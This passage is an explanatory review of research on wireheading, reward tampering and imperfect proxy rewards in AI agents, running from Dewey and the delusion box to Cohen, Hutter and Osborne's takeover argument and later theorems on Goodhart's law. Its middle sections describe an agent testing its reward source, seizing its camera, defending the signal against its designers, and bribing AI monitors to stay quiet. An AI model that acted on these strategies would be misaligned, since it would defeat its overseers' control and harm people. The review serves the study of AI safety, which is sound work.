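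Dewey replied that being able to alter the calculation is not a reason to do so. An agent that values certain outcomes uses its present utility function to judge possible futures, including futures in which that function has changed. If the robot that aims to win games considers rewriting its scoring so that every position counts as a win, it will foresee winning fewer games and reject the idea. This answers Welch in principle, but designers still have to build a machine whose goal is about the world. One early reader asked how anyone would tell a system to maximise temperature rather than some perception of temperature, which is the same difficulty as in the case of the robot with the warm cup. Tyler thought that the designs differed but that both were likely to wirehead unless somebody took special care.

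Others accepted the problem but thought they could contain it. Welch suggested building the reward so deeply into the machine that an agent couldn't reach it without destroying itself. He expected an arms race between such workarounds and growing intelligence, which might limit how intelligent agents could become. Another suggestion was to wall off the agent's "brain" and train the agent not to damage itself. Omohundro had already argued that an intelligent system would treat such barriers as problems to solve. In the example, a barrier lowers the agent's chance of success and more intelligence raises it, so a barrier that stops one agent may not stop a more intelligent successor.

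Dewey presented the paper at the AGI-11 conference that summer. He later recalled that most people seemed to understand the basic argument, but that almost nobody was convinced the problem was urgent or solvable. Some asked why anyone would want to control such a machine. Others said that their systems had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness, instead of one.

Having several signals doesn't by itself avoid the argument. The agent still has to choose one action, and if it weighs the signals against each other to do so, AI-RL's formula applies to the weighted total. Drives that can be satisfied might help a little, since an agent that is no longer hungry gains nothing from more food, but it could still gain from controlling the signal that indicates it has eaten. Extra drives can also create new shortcuts. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of wireheading with drives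 of this kind, describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a curiosity-driven agent a "noisy TV" and an action to change the channel. The television supplied reward for curiosity but didn't help with the task.

Hibbard also accepted that Dewey's paper showed problems with RL. He attributed these problems to the usual restriction to rewards that the environment sends to the agent, and thought other kinds of utility function could avoid them.

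Another of Welch's objections matters more for today's systems. He doubted that any practical AI would choose its actions by simulating the future. His example was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned from a very large number of games to estimate its chance of winning from any position. According to Welch, it simply picks the move that "felt" best, even when it seems to be moving a piece to protect it. An agent that acts on such habits might keep obeying because obedience had always been rewarded, without ever calculating whether seizing control of the reward would get it more. Tyler replied that predicting a reward usually requires predicting the circumstances that bring it. Welch agreed that people think ahead, but held that they do so through learned habits of thought, without an underlying planner. If so, his account doesn't rule out a trained network learning to plan how to take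 control of the reward.

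## Would a capable agent take control of its own reward?

Dewey defined his agent as one whose goal is the reward it observes. But designers use reward to convey something about the world, for example that the river is cleaner, and an agent that understood this might keep cleaning the river even when it could fake the signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would instead test whether its reward depends on the river or only on the signal, and find that only the signal counts. It would then secure the signal against anyone who might interfere, including its designers.

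The conclusion had appeared in earlier work. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) wrote that RL gives an agent a "dangerous incentive" to gain power over its own reward, and Ring and Orseau reached a similar result in the same year as Dewey's paper. The 2022 argument rests on six explicit assumptions, so readers can identify any they dispute.

### The delusion box

The delusion box from the previous section lets an agent write its own observations. Ring and Orseau (2011) considered what four kinds of agent, all resembling AIXI, would do with one. The RL agent would use it, because its goal depends only on its inputs. The problem isn't confined to RL, since agents that seek a goal or accurate predictions also didn't behave completely as expected. The prediction-seeking agent, for instance, could make its predictions come true by giving itself inputs that never change. Only the knowledge-seeking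 agent behaved completely as expected, because observations it writes itself teach it nothing about the world.

Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their programs. They found that, under reasonable circumstances, the RL agent "behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive". Once the box supplies maximum reward on every step, the agent can increase its total only by lasting for more steps. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the box a precise analogy to the original wireheading experiments. Unlike the rats in those experiments, which forgot to eat, this agent would look after itself very carefully.

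### Changing the reward function or changing what it sees

The robot with the warm cup fools the sensor, but it could instead rewrite the program that computes its reward so that every temperature earned a 1. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. Tampering with the reward function means changing the program that turns information into reward, or corrupting the feedback that people use to correct it. Tampering with the function's inputs means changing the information that reaches the program. A self-driving car would do this if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stopped driving.

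Everitt and colleagues illustrate both problems in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. In one version, one floor tile sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent steps on its tile. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, it can get 3 points a step instead of the 1 that the designers intended. In another version, the agent can stick fake diamonds on its own camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with them and then going to the goal area.

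An agent that shares a camera with its reward function blinds itself when it tampers with that camera. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool it and still see where it is going, so Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper.

But if the program rewards rocks by mistake, an agent that collects rocks is maximising the reward function as written, without tampering with anything. Keeping the agent away from the tiles and the lens would not help.

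Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard RL agent *may* have tampering as an instrumental goal. Their diagrams of what can influence what can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that it has one. For example, an agent that already gets maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing its reward function.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen (2022) goes further and says that tampering with the reward function is not a real problem for agents that plan with a world model. If designers give such an agent its reward function, it doesn't need to predict the function, so it never considers changing it. This argument resembles Dewey's reply to Welch. But giving the agent its reward function doesn't protect the function's inputs, because the agent still has to learn how its actions affect what the camera records.

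### The magic box and the piece of paper

The main example in the 2022 paper concerns inputs. In it, the designers have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 tracking exactly how good the world is, though no real designers could have one. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The number on the box is the true reward, so the designers have not chosen a bad proxy.

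In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, Cohen says that designers can't just tell the agent to make the world better, because nobody has a clear method for turning that sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. Language models now follow written instructions fairly well, but they learned to do so partly from reward, and some physical process had to deliver that reward.

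Two hypotheses could explain the agent's rewards. Under the box hypothesis (Cohen's "distal" model), reward equals the number on the box. Under the camera hypothesis (Cohen's "proximal" model), reward equals the number the camera records. Both hypotheses predicted every reward equally well, so if the agent began 90% sure of the box hypothesis, it is still 90% sure after a thousand rewards.

The agent can test the box and camera hypotheses with a piece of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the box hypothesis. No result could have favoured the box hypothesis, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

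The agent might not even need the paper, because an accidental error could give it the same evidence. Cohen's essay notes that for agents trained on labelled true and false statements, a single labelling mistake would disprove the hypothesis that the labels track truth. A smudge on the camera lens could provide similar evidence, and human graders often make mistakes.

Whether a deliberate test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent has left to use the answer. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and control of the camera would earn 1. Let *q* be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, *N* the number of steps left and *c* the reward that the test costs. If the agent could take control easily, the test would pay when

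$$0.4\,q\,N > c$$

If the agent loses 1 point by running the test and has five steps left, the test is worthwhile only if *q* is above 50%. With a million steps left, *q* only has to be above 1 in 400,000.

But knowing that reward comes from the camera doesn't give the agent control of the camera. After the test, it faces the decision from the previous section, where it needed a 95% chance of success before it would risk being switched off. The experiment explains why the agent would want the signal, but we need a separate argument to show that it could keep it.

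### Why the agent would not stop at the paper

If the agent left the sheet of paper in place, people would notice and take it down. Even with no people around, an asteroid or a cosmic ray could damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter argue in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that the agent can always use more energy to make such events less likely. It would therefore compete with people for all the energy on Earth to build defenses around its camera.

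The gains soon become tiny, but they don't reach zero. In Cohen's example, an agent raises its chance of a million years of maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If failure would leave it with no reward, the improvement adds 0.9 years of maximum reward in expectation. Unlike a person, this agent has no better use for the energy.

The podcast's hosts objected that an intelligent agent could simply alter the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would have to do both. If it only changed the memory cell, people would shut it down the next day, and it would lose all later rewards. He also doubts that moderately capable agents would attempt small takeovers, because people would switch off an agent that did anything visibly bad and couldn't defend itself. This makes the argument hard to test on weaker systems.

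### The six assumptions

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the argument moves uncertainty about the future into its assumptions. They are, in slightly simplified form:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a very strong bias against the camera hypothesis.
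4. It can separate the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough ways to act can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

**Forming hypotheses.** Cohen imagines an agent that designers keep giving new video games, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points, check the guess and then exploit it. An agent that treats depressed patients would likewise have to work out what is making each patient unhappy. The best counterexample is a narrow task such as winning at chess, where an agent can earn a great deal of reward without any idea of where reward comes from. The researcher Alex Turner objects more generally that trained agents need not aim at reward. Cohen replies that no agent could collect reward far better than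 people do without trying to.

**Learning rationally.** An agent that was bad at deciding what to find out would be bad at most difficult jobs, so the second assumption is a natural default. But Cohen has designed a theoretical pessimistic agent that violates it by expecting the worst from anything new. Developers might also violate it by accident, because the drift penalty in RLHF keeps a language model close to human behaviour. Cohen expects such penalties to become much less useful once RL agents generally outperform people, so developers who wanted the most capable agent would have a reason to drop them.

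**No strong bias.** The chess player is an exception here too. If an agent has never encountered anything but chess, "reward comes from winning" is a very short description of its world. The rival hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records the results. Suppose the agent in the example above gives shorter hypotheses more weight, as AIXI does. With a million steps left, it would test a camera hypothesis only if that hypothesis was at most about 18 bits longer than the box hypothesis. With a billion steps left, the limit rises only to about 28 bits. So even a very long life can't make up for a large difference in hypothesis length.

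But an agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so including one more camera adds little complexity. Cohen mentions two exceptions that do useful work in toy worlds: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. He doubts that such exceptions will last, because he expects developers to build advanced agents on top of pretrained world models. Language models fit that prediction. A language model rewarded for proving theorems may never act outside a proof checker, but its pretraining text describes proof checkers, computers and the people who run them.

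One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent to reject the camera hypothesis by covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the "doesn't count" button. Each lesson makes the unwanted hypothesis a little more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough lessons could rule it out in practice.

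To claim that an experiment would lose an agent a lot of reward is to claim that no version of it would lose only a little, which is hard to know when the agent is cleverer than oneself. The clearest exception is an agent with a short horizon. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, honest work at 0.6 points per step is worth 60 points, while a takeover that earned nothing for 1,000 steps and the maximum forever after would be worth about 0.004 points. Cohen warns, however, that if an agent that cares only about the next hour could break the clock in an hour and a half, the hour might never officially end.

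Another exception is more relevant to today's systems, and Cohen concedes in his essay that the paper should have listed it separately. An agent that no longer receives reward can't run the experiment, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. If it still cared about the reward it would have received, it would have to pursue reward under both hypotheses at once. In the magic-box case, it would guard a piece of paper with a 1 on it and also make the world as good as possible. That outcome is much better for people than the original one, though the agent would still have enormous power. Most language models receive no reward after release, so the exception may cover them, unless they had already settled the question during training. It would not cover the agents that Silver and Sutton predict, which would keep learning from reward for years.

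**Possibility.** The argument for this assumption is the weakest of the six. Many things that no theory forbids are still out of reach, and groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen relies on the number of ways a capable agent could act, even if it can only write text. He cites role-plays in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded two out of three people to give him more access. Three games between humans are weak evidence about how people would fare against a machine, though they do suggest that people overestimate their own resistance. The best case against the assumption is physical containment. If the agent and its operator were sealed in a room together and the agent cared only about reward earned before the door opened, one might be able to show that it could not affect anything outside in time.

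The sixth assumption, that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, is close to a definition of "sufficiently advanced". The main doubt is whether the agent's opponents would be less capable, since people might use other powerful AI systems to watch it. Cohen argues that those systems would also have an incentive to control their own rewards, so the agent could offer them maximum reward forever in exchange for staying quiet. Two equally capable agents could share the resources needed to build a fortress that protected both of their reward signals.

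This reply works only if the guards are long-term reward maximisers too. A guard with a short horizon would get nothing from a promise about the distant future, and a guard that imitates careful people has no reward to secure. Even a guard that wanted the deal would have to trust a stronger agent to honour it once that agent no longer needed help. So the argument works much better against a chain of similar RL agents than against a mixture of different designs.

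### One author's estimate

Cohen's essay puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if developers deploy human-level general AI by 2070. The catastrophe itself could come later, since he sets no deadline for going from human-level AI to AI that could take over the world. He arrives at the figure by adding up the ways in which humanity might survive:

| Route to survival | Cohen's credence |
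|---|---|
| Governments ban such agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group, or a few, stops everyone else without using dangerously advanced AI | 15% |
| One group, or a few, does so with advanced AI that avoids the argument | 13% |
| Fewer than ten developers ever run such agents without precautions | 3% |
| Every such agent run without precautions happens to violate an assumption | 10% |
| **Total** | **61%** |

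Cohen deliberately made these figures more optimistic than his beliefs. He also treated the routes as mutually exclusive, which makes the total as high as possible.

He is less sure of the individual assumptions than the 10% might suggest. For example, he gives a 40% chance that at least 40% of the agents run without precautions would not learn rationally in the required sense. But even if most agents were harmless, a single one that met all six assumptions could be enough for a catastrophe, so we could rely on the assumptions failing only if every agent violated at least one of them.

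Cohen stresses that the 2022 paper passed peer review. That is a reason to trust the step from the assumptions to the conclusion, but reviewers could not check whether future agents will satisfy the assumptions. Most of the estimate doesn't depend on the paper, because 48 of the 61 points come from guesses about whether governments or other groups will manage to stop everybody else. The total is also very sensitive to the last row. If a reader thought safe designs would become standard practice and raised that row from 10% to 49%, the total would reach 100% and Cohen's minimum chance of catastrophe would fall to zero.

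## How far can an imperfect reward function lead a capable agent astray?

If nobody, including the agent, can interfere with the reward, the agent in the magic-box example has no use for its piece of paper, because it can earn reward only in the ways its reward function allows. But the reward function is only a proxy for what the designers want, and an agent can do harm just by maximising that proxy.

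Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. That is far from a catastrophe, and most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting a proxy are harmless too. Several groups have tried to prove what happens when the optimiser is much more capable.

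### Leaving something out

The simplest kind of bad proxy omits something that people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a world with *L* attributes, each of which people want more of, and a robot whose reward covers only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its reward ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something it is rewarded for, and score higher.

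Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, and no attribute can go below 0:

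| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Maximising the proxy makes things better up to a proxy reward of 10. Anyone who tested the system only that far would conclude that the proxy was good.

The final loss is small here because nothing can go below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the reward function must be able to fall very low. Suppose each extra point of revenue lowers well-being by twice as much as the previous one. Ten extra points then lower well-being by 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 points,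 and a system that maximises only revenue will make that trade if well-being can fall that far. A more capable optimiser is worse for people in this model because it takes the same trade-off further.

Designers could forbid the robot to change anything its reward leaves out, and every gain in the proxy would then be a real gain. But in the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for anything else, so the robot would achieve nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly change the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. In the example, people would stop the robot when all four attributes reached 5. Changing the proxy this way only works if the robot changes the world slowly, doesn't waste resources and lets people change its goal.

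### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to optimise however the search proceeds. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

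A proxy reward function is hackable if it and the true reward function rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the two functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that also rewards the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one, although it sometimes gives two unequal choices the same reward.

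This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, but the owner scores them 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If neither exception holds, some small change in the agent's behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

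Considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, doesn't help. But with a finite list of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by excluding the case where the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) all lie on a single line. It also shows that a planner with a perfect reward function can have a similar problem if its world model is wrong, because the model can rank a worse policy above a better one. In that case, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a way to avoid the problem, though looking only a limited distance ahead can keep the planner safe in a weaker sense.

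*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of "unhackable" "clearly too restrictive", since a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from reward functions unrelated to the true one. Skalse and colleagues partly agree, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the error is only that a policy that would do enormous good gets a low proxy reward. That kind of error is mostly harmless, because an agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change and reject it.

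Their result does mean that designers can't trust the reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning the attic, not to conflict with their wider values. The narrow reward is a proxy for those values, and it will be hackable unless something limits the policies the agent can find.

### Rewarding outcomes

Neither of these results shows how much a designer would have to specify to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to quantify this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their theorems cover what they call consequentialist objectives, which depend only on the outcomes of an agent's actions. Objectives such as imitation instead depend on the actions themselves. A consequentialist objective lets designers reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Silver and Sutton's proposal to reward a recipe by whether people like the cake is also consequentialist.

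In the model, the designers fix the proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the designers' wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best average true reward from an agent that understands the world perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to the designers' wishes. If a superintelligent robot maximised the output of an untrained network that scored its camera images, it would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the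 resulting world might look nothing like ours.

An outcome counts as catastrophic if its average true reward is below a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, which lies between these baselines. This definition is loose enough to permit a threshold equal to $V_0$, in which case a result only slightly worse than leaving the robot on the floor would be "catastrophic". The word fits better if the threshold is well below $V_0$.

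In one of the paper's examples, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because a sensor reading crosses a limit and triggers a protective shutdown, so the agent relaxes the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Only altering the simulator is reward tampering, but relaxing the limits could by itself lead to a major blackout.

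### How much would the designers have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_{o}\,p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;\, d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

- $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the proxy. $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward.
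- $o$ is one complete outcome. Its attainability, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, is the chance that an agent that understood the world could bring it about, averaged over all the ways the world might turn out to work. "sup" picks the attainability of the most attainable outcome (strictly, the smallest upper limit).
- $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises an unrelated reward function.
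- Bern(*p*) is a biased coin that lands heads with probability *p*, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures in bits how much one coin differs from another.

For coins that land heads with probabilities *a* and *b*, the difference is

$$a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline term $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a billion, the difference between the coins is 0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits. Dividing this by the attainability gives about 4 billion bits, or roughly 500 megabytes. If the proxy contains less information than that, the average true reward falls below 0.5.

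To see where the two factors come from, imagine a billion ways the world might be, each with a long list of outcomes the agent could achieve, of which one in a thousand is safe. The agent finds itself in one of these worlds and picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward. The designers don't know which world it will be, so their proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half of them. Identifying a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits per world, and getting it right half the time takes about 4.

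Is 500 megabytes a lot? It fits easily on a phone. As human feedback it is demanding, because a choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so designers would need at least 4 billion choices, against the tens of thousands of prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model. But designers can also learn what people value from written text, and the text used to pretrain a large language model runs to terabytes. So these values don't make a safe reward function impossible. The demand becomes prohibitive when attainability is much lower:

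| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Information needed |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 500 kilobytes |
| One in a billion | 500 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 500 gigabytes |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes |
| One in 10¹⁸ | 500,000 terabytes |

The other terms usually matter much less. Reducing the baseline from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises the figure from 4 bits to only 9. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces it from 4 bits to about 0.2.

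Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers for a coding agent. An outcome in their sense is the whole future stream of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down, and a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. However, the formula counts the bits needed to find a safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, 10 bits are enough, however long each outcome's description is. Finding a safe outcome would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare in raw data, since nearly every random string of bits is meaningless, but a short rule could exclude most of the meaningless strings at once, unless each string's reward is unrelated to the rewards of all the others.

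### Can the reward function generalise?

The first theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a blackout a minute later. No real designer would be in that position. The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are achievable gives no information about which are good.

A second theorem relaxes the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable. The chance that the agent can reach the group is then about one in a thousand, and the requirement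 drops from 500 megabytes to about 500 bytes.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation will help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is achievable or none is. Grouping then leaves attainability at one in a billion, and the designers still need 500 megabytes. The truth is presumably between these extremes, but the paper gives no estimate of where.

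The formula also depends only on the most attainable group, which makes the bound fragile. One possible group contains all the futures in which the grid agent changes nothing and its operators carry on as before. An agent could reach one of these futures in almost any world. If they were about equally good, their attainability as a group would be close to 1, and the minimum would be only 4 bits. That makes sense, because designers can easily describe a reward for doing nothing. The theorem is therefore much more convincing for ambitious goals, where designers can't rely on a broad group of familiar outcomes. But showing that ambition makes the minimum so large would take a different theorem.

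### Limiting the optimisation

The agent in these theorems finds the very best policy for its proxy. Real agents don't, and Marklund and colleagues' third theorem shows that this can be an advantage. It starts from $P_0$, an even spread over the best policies that one could choose without any information. The agent then shifts towards policies with a higher expected proxy reward $\hat f(\pi)$, but pays a penalty for moving away from $P_0$. It ends up choosing each policy with a probability proportional to

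$$P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}$$

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to maximising it exactly.

Suppose 1,000 policies are equally likely at the start. Of these, 499 do little, with a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.5. Another 500 are slightly useful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. The last one is a disaster, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

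| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the disaster | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.58 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.01 |

However few bits the designers can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than $V_0$, provided that the starting policies sometimes differ in true reward. Marklund and colleagues call this theorem Goldilocks' law.

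This result is encouraging but weak, because the improvement may be tiny and the theorem doesn't help anyone find the right λ. The proof also uses a particularly convenient proxy, a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. A proxy that consistently rewarded the wrong thing might not help at any level of optimisation pressure. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by using RLHF's drift penalty, which Cohen expects to become less useful.

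The model also fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about the world. If designers could correct the proxy along the way, by learning preferences online, they would not have to foresee every situation. Marklund and colleagues expect this to reduce the burden on designers but leave open whether it would prevent catastrophe. Their theorems also do not cover a network that no longer receives reward after training, unless it has come to act as if it were maximising something.

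### Confusing means with ends

In these theorems, the proxy's errors come from what the designers failed to specify. Human feedback can also introduce a systematic error, because people often choose something as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she does this for her health, an assistant that concludes she loves vegetables will cook more of them when it should look for a healthier ice cream.

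One paper studies a world with three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave usually has to wait a long time. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, from which it can move to the goal. The goal gives a large reward, *M*, and sends the agent back to the common state. If *M* is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average, the best policy earns an average of 99 points every 100 steps, or 0.99 per step.

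Suppose the people giving feedback like to see the agent in the intermediate state because the goal comes next, so the proxy gives that state a reward of 5. An agent that keeps going round gets a proxy reward of 1.05 per step, but one that stays in the intermediate state gets 5. The second agent's true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. The proxy is off by only 6 points in that state, while the goal is worth 100. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of a state's value (what it leads to) into its reward has this effect if *M* is large enough and the wait is long enough.

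A common method of learning rewards can cause the error. It assumes that people compare two short stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. If people also consider where each stretch leads, and the method has unlimited comparisons of single steps, it learns the value of each state instead of its reward. In the three-state world, this can produce the worst result even if *M* is not large.

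Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward that was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Its learned reward is higher for sessions in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

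The failure requires a very rewarding state that the agent can rarely visit and a promising but unrewarding state that it can visit often. Many tasks fit this description, since an agent can usually finish a job only once. But the theorems cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the error to be too restrictive for real settings. The therapist's provider would also notice the problem and fix it, though another such shortcut might appear later.

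### Proxies that pass a strict test

Designers could test an agent's values before letting it act. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a very good test would be enough. They call a proxy for human value catastrophic if maximising it ever harder brings that value down to its lowest possible level, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

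In the first example, an agent controls two switches on a railway. People value the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight on, and at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which one. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. An agent that agrees about the first three cases but values the crash at 1 values three of the four cases correctly, yet it will cause a crash. With 20 switches there are about a million possible settings, and one wrong value among them could be enough to cause a crash. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be a little more lenient, because a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those states too.

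Suppose designers verify that the agent's values differ from theirs by more than a tiny amount in only a tiny fraction of states. In a world that varies continuously, no such test is strict enough. A proxy can pass it and still have a narrow spike in value at the worst possible state, which a strong enough optimiser will find.

Cross and colleagues also return to the model with many attributes, citing an objection by the philosopher Sven Neth, whose preprint *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that leave something out, whereas a proxy could include everything and still be cruder than people's real values. Cross and colleagues find that such a proxy can also fail if it gets the trade-offs wrong. In the content example, a proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue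 100 times as much weight as each of the others would lead the system to a true reward of about 10.3. The maximum possible is 20, and the proxy that ignored two attributes led to 14.1.

Including every attribute in the proxy does guarantee that the agent will take any opportunity to improve one attribute without worsening the others. In the content example, optimizing such a proxy can't push the true reward below 10. The worst case depends on which combinations of attributes are possible, so a complete list of what people value can protect well in one environment and poorly in another.

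### From possible to probable

Cross and colleagues point out that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The proxy with the spike is an unnatural function, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to agree well with human values.

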